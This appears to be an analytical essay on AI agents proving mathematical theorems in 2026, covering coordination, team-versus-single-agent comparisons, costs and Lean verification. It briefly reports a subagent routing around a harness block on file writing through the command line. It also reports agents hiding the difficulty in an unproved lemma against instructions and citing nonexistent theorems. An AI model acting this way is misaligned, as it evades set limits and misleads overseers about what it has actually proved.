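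Nobody can change a statement once it is on the platform, so two agents can work on neighbouring cards without interfering with each other. An agent proving one of Huang's lemmas never needs to open the main theorem. Fixed statements also save computing time, because changing one proof does not require rechecking every proof that depends on it.

On the public platform, a person called the captain sets each project's priorities by choosing an ordered list of milestones, usually the main lemmas in the original paper. The captain must also confirm that each formal statement means what it should. A separate agent helps by translating the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and the captain compares the translation with the original. Contributors also earn credit when other proofs use their statements, which rewards posting lemmas that others can build on.

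The Fermat run gave more of this work to agents. People wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote the other statements, and usually a second agent checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. The agents also kept a shared plan with estimates of how long each part would take, and passed difficult cards to one another. Peng occasionally suggested a priority, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

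The new platform may not be the only reason the later run succeeded where earlier attempts had failed. The Next Web credits the platform alone and describes the model and agents as unchanged, but Anthropic also mentions a new harness and does not say that the model stayed the same. The successful run also reused work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final lines, not counting boilerplate.

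Chen and colleagues point out a similar problem in their own case studies. Six agents using two consumer subscriptions produced 151,000 lines of Lean from a textbook in 13 days, while an earlier project by another group needed 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook. The smaller team had Prove2Me, but it also had newer models, and only a test with the same model in both systems could separate their effects. I still expect the platform mattered a lot for Fermat, because it addressed the failure that Anthropic describes by letting agents look up the state of the project instead of having to remember it.

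### What still went wrong

Prove2Me's agents still duplicated work. About two in five theorem statements inside the Fermat proof files repeat one from another file word for word. Copied material makes up about a fifth of the lines in those files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 of them. The agents could search for cards and reuse them, but they also wrote about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside individual proof files, or 18 for every card. When several agents needed the same small lemma, they often each wrote it themselves. The duplication came partly from letting the agents work independently, and it left a proof that takes nearly six hours to compile on 96 processor cores.

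False statements were a more serious danger. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that based a proof sketch for the sensitivity conjecture on a card that another agent then disproved. The card lacked a condition for a boundary case, and a corrected version soon completed that branch. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, an agent discovered a false statement at 10:10 a.m., and by 12:54 p.m. the team had corrected it and proved everything in that part of the graph.

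Review by other agents did not always catch these errors the first time. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a lemma based on a general argument. A second agent found a counterexample by working through a specific case, before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended, another agent objected to a different lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had cancelled "multiply by r" from both sides of an equation. This works for ordinary nonzero numbers, but on the geometric objects here, multiplying by r can send different points to the same place, so two different maps can become equal after the multiplication. Less than three hours earlier, a Claude agent had made nearly the same mistake in its own work and caught it. Copies of one model may well be prone to the same errors, which is a reason to have reviewers calculate examples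 as well as read the argument.

Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma, so these mistakes risked delaying the project more than making the final theorem wrong. An agent could have spent days trying to prove a false lemma, and any proof sketch that relied on that lemma would have been useless.

Wrong definitions can be harder to notice, because a theorem about the wrong object may still be provable, and the error carries over to every later proof that uses the definition. In the Fermat project, a wrong definition could have prevented the proof from being completed, but it could not have changed what was proved, because the final statement is about ordinary whole numbers. If a project's main theorem depends on newly written definitions, an error in them can change what is proved, which is why Prove2Me asks captains to check them.

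Some branches stalled because many finished pieces depended on a single unfinished one. By the ninth day, the agents had completed all sixteen steps of one part of the argument, but it still needed one foundational result. Two of the deepest parts remained unfinished until the last evening. When the agents proved the final missing statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August, both parts and Fermat's Last Theorem were complete within seconds. The number of proved cards was therefore a poor guide to how close the team was to finishing.

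The agents' time estimates were not much better. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a result about elliptic curves, would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that night. They later estimated "weeks" for another step that took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an agent realized that a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part. They also underestimated a lemma, which they expected to take days until an agent found that it depended on a theorem they expected to take months.

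When a branch looked too hard, changing the question was sometimes the best response. On the tenth day, an agent replaced a difficult statement about modular curves with an algebraic version that let the team use lemmas it already had.

The zeta team had different problems, because so much information passed through its coordinator. The coordinator credited the fourth referee with the repair that A had proposed, and the draft paper repeated the mistake. The team also nearly lost the two-thirds result. A technical error stopped E2-pairs minutes after it had saved the proof of its inequality, before it had written up how to apply the inequality to the zeros. The coordinator read the saved file, checked the proof and restarted the subagent within eight minutes. The harness had blocked E2-pairs from creating a report file with its normal writing tool, and the proof might have been lost if the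 subagent had not written the file through the command line.

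## Whether many agents do better than one

None of the runs described so far had a control group. If a strong model works on a problem 10,000 times, it gets 10,000 chances to find a proof whether or not its copies communicate. A study can credit teamwork only if it shows that the team did better than the same model would have done with the same computing power and no teammates.

### What repeated attempts can do

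Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so the failure of one tells you nothing about the next. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
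| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that finds a proof in only one of every 1,000 attempts will almost certainly find at least one if it is run 10,000 times, though it would look useless to someone who tried it once.

They also have to recognize a correct proof. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts produce about ten correct proofs and 9,990 failures. If every failure looked like a proof, a referee who wrongly accepted 1% of them would accept about a hundred. Repeated attempts are therefore much more useful when a computer can check the answers.

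The formula also depends on the attempts being independent, and attempts by similar minds often aren't. Mathematicians had been attempting the unit distance problem for 80 years, and Noga Alon of Princeton told OpenAI that, in his view, everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. But most people believed Erdős's conjecture, and the construction that refutes it uses algebraic number theory, where few of them would have looked. Copies of one model have more in common than mathematicians do, because they all had the same training. If that training steers every copy away from the right idea, making more attempts won't help.

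An average success rate can hide this. Dmitry Rybin estimates in *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search* that GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from the spring of 2026, solves minor open problems 0.4% of the time in one attempt. If every such problem had a 0.4% chance, 1,000 attempts at each would solve 98% of them. But the average would also be 0.4% if the model always solved one problem in 250 and never solved the others, and then the extra 999 attempts would solve nothing more. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. If problems vary at all in difficulty, repeated attempts will solve fewer of them than if every problem had the average chance.

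### What communication can add

The best argument for letting agents communicate is that they can save partial progress. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas and an attempt has a 1% chance of finding each. An agent that must find all three in one attempt succeeds one time in a million. If agents can save and share each lemma when one of them finds it, they need about 100 attempts per lemma, or 300 in total.

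This only works if the agents know which lemmas they need and can tell when they have proved one. The Fermat team could do both, because it was following a known proof and Lean checked every card. On an open problem, working out which lemmas would be enough is often the hard part. A single agent that saved its lemmas in a file would also get most of the benefit, so the example supports keeping a memory more than it supports using many agents, though several agents would fill the memory faster.

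Agents can also tell each other which ideas have failed, or find mistakes in each other's work. But messages make the attempts less independent. If all 10,000 agents read about the same promising but wrong idea, they may all spend the day on it. OpenAI's separate groups were a reasonable compromise, because a bad idea in one group did not automatically reach the others.

There is also a theoretical argument against teams. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has read and worked out, and M a message that someone writes on the basis of C. Then

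I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that has C could always write the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done, so with ideal reasoning it should be at least as accurate.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in C. Tran and Kiela point out that real models overlook or confuse things in long texts, and that a team that divides the material well may do better. The assumption fails for a job the size of Navier–Stokes because one agent can't take in all the material at once. Rybin puts the context window of current models, the amount of text they can take in at once, at 400,000 tokens. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote would fill 325,000 such windows. Like a team, a single agent would have to rely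 on summaries, though these would be of its own earlier work.

A single agent would also be very slow. At 50 tokens a second, which Rybin gives as a typical speed, it would need about 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. A company that wants an answer within a week has to run many agents in parallel, but they don't necessarily have to communicate with each other. The realistic alternative to a team of 10,000 agents is therefore 10,000 agents working separately.

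### What one agent has done alone

The unit distance disproof shows how much a single model can do. OpenAI writes that the model was general-purpose, was not trained specifically for mathematics, and had no software guiding it through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

Erdős's own construction starts with a square grid. A point far enough from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 can be written as 5² + 0², which gives four directions, and as 3² + 4², which gives eight. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these distances into 1. Larger grids allow distances with even more neighbours, although the number grows slowly.

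The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so give many more differences of length 1. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as a grid in a higher-dimensional space, which the model flattened into the plane like a shadow. The proof uses theory that algebraic number theorists already knew well to show that suitable number systems exist.

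A large team would probably have added little here. Most of the difficulty was connecting two distant subjects, and an agent either thinks of that connection or doesn't. Repeated attempts suit a problem like this. Rybin calculates that the solution cost less than $100.

OpenAI later tested how repeatable the proof was, using varying amounts of test-time compute. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats a claim that a later model succeeded in about 48% of single attempts. This is hearsay, but if it is right, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, leaving a team almost no room to improve. However, OpenAI chose this problem because a model had already solved it, so the tests are a poor guide to problems that no model has solved.

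The October release is broader evidence, because almost all of its results came from one agent and one prompt. OpenAI attributes them to an "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to its Navier–Stokes announcement, so this was apparently the same model or a closely related one. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the results include the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction.

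Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model. It made progress on 372 of them (9%), and OpenAI claims to have solved roughly 234 (about 6%) in full. Leech and colleagues also note that the results include 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI models compiled the list.

Some of these results are more secure than others. By 10 October, about 156 of the 372 (42%) had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs and withdrawn three papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Other papers could also fail because of an error in a result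 they rely on. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release. If few other withdrawals follow, three out of 722 would still be a very low error rate.

The average result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote at least 6,500 times as many. If the failed attempts in October were about as long as the successful ones, all 4,000 problems together took at most 80 billion tokens, fewer than the Navier–Stokes proof alone. The estimate leaves out the 7/8 theorem about the zeta function, which Leech and colleagues assume took far more computing power.

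The model can solve open problems alone, so it doesn't generally need a team. But we can't tell from the release whether the hardest problems required one. The model failed on more than 3,600 problems, and OpenAI has not reported what happens if it tries those a hundred more times, or if a hundred agents that can talk to each other try them. The 7/8 theorem is weak evidence that the most important results needed something extra, which might have been a team or just a much longer run.

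### Simple and elaborate agents on the same problems

A Google DeepMind study, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a direct comparison. The team built several agents that write proofs directly in Lean. The basic agent is a set of subagents that each draft a proof, read Lean's error messages, revise the draft and leave themselves notes for the next round. The subagents never see each other's work, so the formula for repeated attempts applies to them.

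In the full version, the subagents share their drafts, and other agents compare and rank them by how plausible, clear and new they are. The subagents usually continue from highly ranked drafts. They can also send part of the proof to AlphaProof, a program trained to prove theorems in Lean.

The full version solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it was run on, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences.

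They then ran the basic version 100 times on each of the nine Erdős problems, and it solved all nine. On most of them, the full version cost roughly twice as much per success. Sharing and AlphaProof seem to have helped on two harder problems, numbers 125 and 138, where the full version cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic one and finished sooner.

Problem 125 is to determine how common the sums of two numbers are, where the first has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second has only those digits in base 4. In one run, AlphaProof proved the routine lemmas but failed on the main one. The subagent decided that this lemma was too big and split off two smaller ones, and AlphaProof then proved everything. At least part of the advantage on this problem therefore came from AlphaProof, a specialized tool, which also made the basic version more efficient when it was added there.

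Problem 138 is better evidence that sharing drafts helps. A row of red and blue beads must have at least nine beads to guarantee three evenly spaced beads of one colour, and at least 35 to guarantee four. The agent proved that the difference between successive minimum lengths grows without limit as the number of evenly spaced beads increases. AlphaProof made no clear difference to the basic version's costs on this problem, so the shared drafts probably explain most of the full version's advantage.

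The comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved. That makes the basic version's perfect score more impressive, but it also means nobody knows which of the other 344 problems the basic version might have solved, or whether the full version would do as well on new problems. The full version's costs are uncertain because it ran only ten times per problem.

The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organized. When Tsoukalas and colleagues put smaller Gemini models into the basic agent, it solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof by itself also solved none. For those models p was zero or close to it. The failed runs on other problems also had many errors in common. Agents often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when they were told not to. Others relied on supposedly published theorems that do not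 exist. More copies of agents that make the same errors would probably fail in the same way.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later tried a much simpler agent on the same 492 OEIS conjectures, most of which have probably had little attention from mathematicians. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave ordinary language models a command line, a text editor, Lean and some mathematical software, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the conjectures, more than three times as many as DeepMind's full version, at a similar cost per solution.

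Much of this improvement may come from newer models rather than the simpler design, because Adamczewski's models were two or three months newer than the one DeepMind used. A second test in the same paper is fairer because it uses the same models for both designs. On a random 100 of the conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture, Adamczewski compared the simple agent with one that could start subagents, keep a to-do list and store memories. The more elaborate agent did no better. With only 100 conjectures, the test could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected a large one.

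Adamczewski also found that spending ten times as much on each conjecture solves about ten percentage points more of them. At that rate, going from solving 20% of the problems to solving 80% would take a millionfold increase in spending, whereas the formula predicts that about seven times as many attempts would be enough if all problems were equally hard. Adamczewski's agents spent the money on longer runs rather than fresh attempts, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes a similar pattern for repeated attempts at benchmark questions, where each further percentage point tends to multiply the cost. This is probably because the problems differ enormously in difficulty. A bigger budget soon solves the problems that the agents could nearly solve already, and then has much less effect on the others.

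### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Several research groups have compared single agents with teams given the same computing power, on tasks outside research mathematics. The single agents usually do as well or better.

Tran and Kiela used questions that require a chain of facts, such as finding a person through their employer's home town. They compared one agent with five kinds of team, including debates, specialists with different roles, and workers who each take a step and pass on the result. Each team got the same total number of thinking tokens as the single agent. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the debating team and 34.2% for a team that divided the question into parallel parts. With 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning, the debating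 team averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. Tran and Kiela also found that some models do not keep strictly to their token budget, which can favour teams because they call the model several times.

*PACE* (2026), a broader comparison, found a similar result. It pools nine studies with 516 team set-ups, which scored on average 2.6 percentage points below their study's baseline. One study supplied 180 of the set-ups and had the worst average, so the exact figure depends heavily on it. The baseline was often self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. That method is no use for an open problem, where the most common answer may well be wrong.

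Teams may help only when a single agent is weak. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. They found that teams tend to help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it solves more. In a further check, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. The rule would favor teams in mathematics, because single agents fail on most open problems.

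The rule has not held up well elsewhere, though. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested it on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. One agent talked to the customer and made plans, another used the company's database, and a third gave advice on policy. Under equal limits on how much they could write, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than a single agent. It lost even in the two cases where the rule predicted a win. Without a limit, it could at best match the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Part of the problem was the team's design, since the planner never saw a description of the database tools and the database agent often did something slightly different from what the planner had asked for. Adamczewski's test doesn't fit the rule well either, because subagents did not help even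 though every model solved less than 45% of the conjectures.

All these experiments used far easier tasks than an open problem, and most gave each agent only a short time to work. Dividing a task among agents adds overhead and brings few benefits when the task fits comfortably in one context window, as a customer service call does. It may help more with a proof that takes billions of tokens. Existing research also suggests that mathematics may be an exception. Yang and Shi cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than self-consistency, even at up to ten times the cost, but did better on the mathematics questions of a very hard exam.

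### When a team is worth its cost

The simplest approach to a new open problem is to give it to one agent, and then to more agents that work separately. If even a few percent of attempts succeed, there is little reason to build anything more complicated. A team makes more sense when separate attempts keep failing but produce pieces that others could build on, or when the work is too long for one agent to keep track of. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, involved almost 30,000 theorems, far too many for one agent's context window.

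Navier–Stokes may be another such case, but OpenAI's run can't confirm it without a comparison. That would take a second run with the same model, 130 billion tokens and starting material, including the Euler solution, but with no messages between agents and nobody passing ideas between groups. If the separate agents also found a proof, the messages were probably not essential. Failure would suggest that working as a team helped, although with only one run of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment would also need a version of the model that had not learned the published proof.

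Repeating the Navier–Stokes run several times would cost tens of millions of dollars. The Euler problem would be a much cheaper test. At a rough estimate of $40,000 a run, OpenAI could attempt it ten times with messages and ten times without for about $800,000, less than it spent on the Navier–Stokes proof.

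## Success rates and costs

Failed attempts cost money too, so the price of a solved problem depends on how often the agents fail. If an attempt costs c dollars on average and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then the average cost of a solution is

c / p.

If each attempt costs $300 and 3% of attempts succeed, a solution costs $10,000 on average. A developer that counted only its successful attempts would report $300 or less. To calculate the real cost, readers need to know how many problems the developer tried.

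### Tao's criticisms

Developers rarely give that number. Terence Tao criticized this in a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, he argues that most of the evidence about AI and mathematics does not come from controlled experiments. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already published. In April, Tao had told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

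Tao also suggests a way to make claims about AI more precise. He writes the general claim as a sentence with blanks to fill in: some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. People often disagree about the claim because they have filled in the blanks differently. For the Navier–Stokes result, most of the blanks have at least rough answers, but the success rate is missing.

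### FrontierMath Erdős

One remedy is to choose the problems before running the models and then report every result. Epoch AI did this in FrontierMath Erdős, a test of 68 conjectures, all open in August, that it released on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 that the site listed as unsolved. Bloom had previously criticized the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, since many are obscure and can be solved by routine methods once somebody looks at them. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that for this list he wanted problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

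Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has mathematical software and a stored collection of 476,000 papers, but no internet access or human help. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that the proof establishes exactly the right statement. These rules address most of Tao's objections, but they can't fully address his point about prior literature. No model could copy a complete solution to an open problem, but a solution may still be a small change to a published argument.

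GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

One of the two solutions concerns the prime numbers that divide the sum of at least one pair from any set of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in the 1930s that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n, which grows much faster than log n. The other solution disproved a conjecture about how many colours certain infinite graphs need.

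The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, and the other 66 each used up their $300 budget. The total was 66 × $300 + $465 = $20,265, or about $10,100 per solution, and failed attempts made up 98% of it. If Epoch AI had published only its successes, the cost of solving two significant open problems with AI would have appeared to be $465.

Epoch AI recalculated these figures after the run. It had metered the run at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so the failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI also dropped a third solution because it had cost $405, which was over the $300 cut-off. Without the cut-off, the run cost about $37,000 for three solutions, or roughly $12,000 each.

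Epoch AI then tried the same model on the same problems with larger budgets and varied set-ups:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

It also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, but every attempt failed. In total it spent over $220,000 on five solutions, more than $44,000 each. Spending about eleven times as much raised the share of conjectures solved from 3% to 7%. As with the OEIS conjectures, the model could solve a few problems almost every time and a few others occasionally, but it could not solve most of them.

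GPT-6 Astra would probably score about 3% again on this list, since it solved problems 74 and 126 every time. The gap between 3% and 0% is less certain, because a model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would score zero about 13% of the time.

Requiring Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary research. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the original proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on. Rybin put the cost of finding that proof at under $100, but the model would probably still have failed this test because it would have run out of money while formalizing the proof.

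All these scores date from the test's release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's benchmark tracker, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This figure is not comparable with the 3% because it combines every solver, with any budget and any number of attempts, and nobody has counted the failures.

### First Proof

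Mathematicians built another test, First Proof, from problems they had already solved but not published, so each problem has a solution of known length that no model can look up.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research for anyone to try, and kept the answers encrypted in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five of the company's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof of problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its researchers sometimes told the model to retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they submitted the best of a few attempts. Harvard University, where one of the organizers works, reports that AI systems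 collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some proofs were nearly impossible to check and the human contribution was often unclear. Most of the problems that Tao complained about in July had already come up in this round.

For the next round, in June, the organizers ran four systems themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human input. They recruited 30 expert referees, who didn't know which system had written each solution. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

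Four systems together solved seven of the ten problems. By First Proof's later count, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five on its own. ProofCouncil, an academic harness that mostly calls the same model many times, solved seven. That last score is slightly uncertain, because *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as "six or seven".

Part of the difficulty is that referees have to decide how serious an error is. On problem 1, one referee considered ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. Both grades are passes, so the disagreement didn't affect the score. But "major revisions" is a fail, and some referees asked the editors where the line was between minor and major revisions. The editors told them to consider whether they would trust a specialist to fix the error without anyone checking the correction,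 and two competent referees could easily disagree about that.

ProofCouncil only partly answered Problem 3, which asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that it may hold for all p up to 1/3, but could prove this only for p below 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not find that result. It proved the inequality for some other values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The editors passed the answer, which seems fair because the human solution was also partial, but "solved" means something weaker here than it does in Lean.

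Even unpublished problems can closely resemble published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University set problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands he had already answered in print. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve it fairly quickly, but anyone else might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof.

First Proof repeated the test in October with ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them for $36 and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with freely downloadable weights, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Wrong answers now lost points, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, left half the questions unanswered. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege got three right,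 which is 30% of the ten problems and 60% of the five it answered.

### The cost of a solved problem

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August look far cheaper than Epoch AI's. OpenAI put the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, which most naturally means all ten together, or about $200 each. That fits the very rough estimate by Leech and colleagues of $100 to $1,000 for an average result in October. Willison (2026), however, took OpenAI's figure to mean less than $2,000 for each result.

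OpenAI calculated the $2,000 figure using the prices of the cheaper Sol model, although it ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra. At Astra's later prices, the cost would be nearer $4,000. The figure covers finding the solutions, and OpenAI mentions the manuscripts and Lean proofs as later steps. Most importantly, it excludes the cost of failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that there were some, in a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*: "And yes we did try other major problems without success."

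He didn't say how many other problems OpenAI failed to solve. If every attempt cost $400, the average for the successes at Astra's prices, ten failures would raise the cost per result to $800, and 240 would raise it to $10,000, the same as in FrontierMath Erdős.

In October, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. It made progress on 9% of them and, by the company's count, fully solved 6%. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

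| Test or release | Problems tried | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts with GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 5 | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |
| First Proof, June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| First Proof, June, ProofCouncil | 10 | 7 | $3,186 | $455 |
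| First Proof, October, GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | $36 | $5 |
| First Proof, October, ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
| OpenAI's August results | Not disclosed | 10, some partly | $2,000 for the successes | Unknown |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | $400,000 to $4 million | $1,700 to $17,000 |

The October estimate may well be too low, because failures tend to cost more than successes. An agent can stop once it finds a proof, but otherwise it will often keep going until its budget runs out. In June, ProofCouncil's spending per problem ranged from $36 to $951, and the most expensive was a problem in metric geometry on which no system made substantial progress.

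The First Proof problems are cheap to solve mostly because they are easier. Somebody had already solved each one in a few pages, sometimes within days. Even among these problems, the last few solutions are expensive. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone and cost 52 times as much.

### Why a 3% score is compatible with famous results

A low success rate can still produce many successes. At 3%, a company that tries 4,000 problems will solve about 120 of them. If it publishes only those, readers won't see the other 3,880 or so attempts that failed.

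The budgets also differ. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 per problem, while OpenAI spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes, enough for more than 10,000 attempts at $300 each. The companies can also use models that outsiders can't yet test.

The choice of problems may matter even more. After OpenAI announced its August results, Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, and thezvi quotes his report that it had solved half of them within 24 hours. Alpöge says the model worked autonomously with a generic prompt and no internet access. A few weeks later, two versions of Claude Fable solved none of Bloom's 68 problems. Both results can be right because OpenAI had already shown that an AI model could solve its ten problems, whereas Bloom chose difficult, interesting problems without knowing whether any model could solve them.

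Alpöge's result is good evidence that Claude Fable could have made several of the August discoveries if someone had asked it the right questions, but it doesn't show that the model can solve half of all open problems. The fixed test is a better guide to what someone can expect from spending a few hundred dollars on a new problem, if the problem is about as hard as Bloom's.

### Falling prices

Any of these costs can go out of date within months. Between First Proof's tests in June and October, the cost per solved problem fell from $23 to $5 for OpenAI's model used on its own, and from $455 to $210 for ProofCouncil. If costs kept falling at those rates, a solution that costs $10,000 today would cost between about $100 and $1,000 a year from now. This projection is very rough because the two tests used different problems, and part of the drop for OpenAI's model may be due to the switch from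 the premium Pro version in June to the standard GPT-6 Astra in October.

Lower prices alone won't make many more problems solvable. When Epoch AI spent eleven times as much on GPT-6 Astra, it solved only three more of the 68 problems, and an elevenfold price cut would allow the same extra attempts on the original budget. Better models seem to matter more. By the end of October, 12 more of Bloom's conjectures had been solved, many by an internal OpenAI model. That model's results that month cost perhaps $100 to $1,000 each on average, which is not far from Epoch AI's $300 limit, although the model did not have to produce a Lean proof for every result.

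## Checking a proof by computer

Epoch AI counts a problem as solved only if there is a proof in Lean, and several of the best-known results of 2026 also came with one. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody has read the proof. But "checked in Lean" can mean anything from a tick mark in a text editor to a day of tests by dozens of volunteers, and a tick mark is not enough when an AI model wrote the proof.

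### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement comes after the colon, and the proof, `rfl`, comes after `:=`. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean defines whole numbers by counting up from zero, so when it unfolds the definitions of 2, 4 and the plus sign, both sides become zero followed by four steps to the next number. If the right side were 5, the two sides would unfold to different numbers and Lean would report an error.

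Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. The number 3 has the type "whole number", and `rfl` above has the type "2 + 2 = 4". A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean works out the proof's type and checks that it matches the statement.

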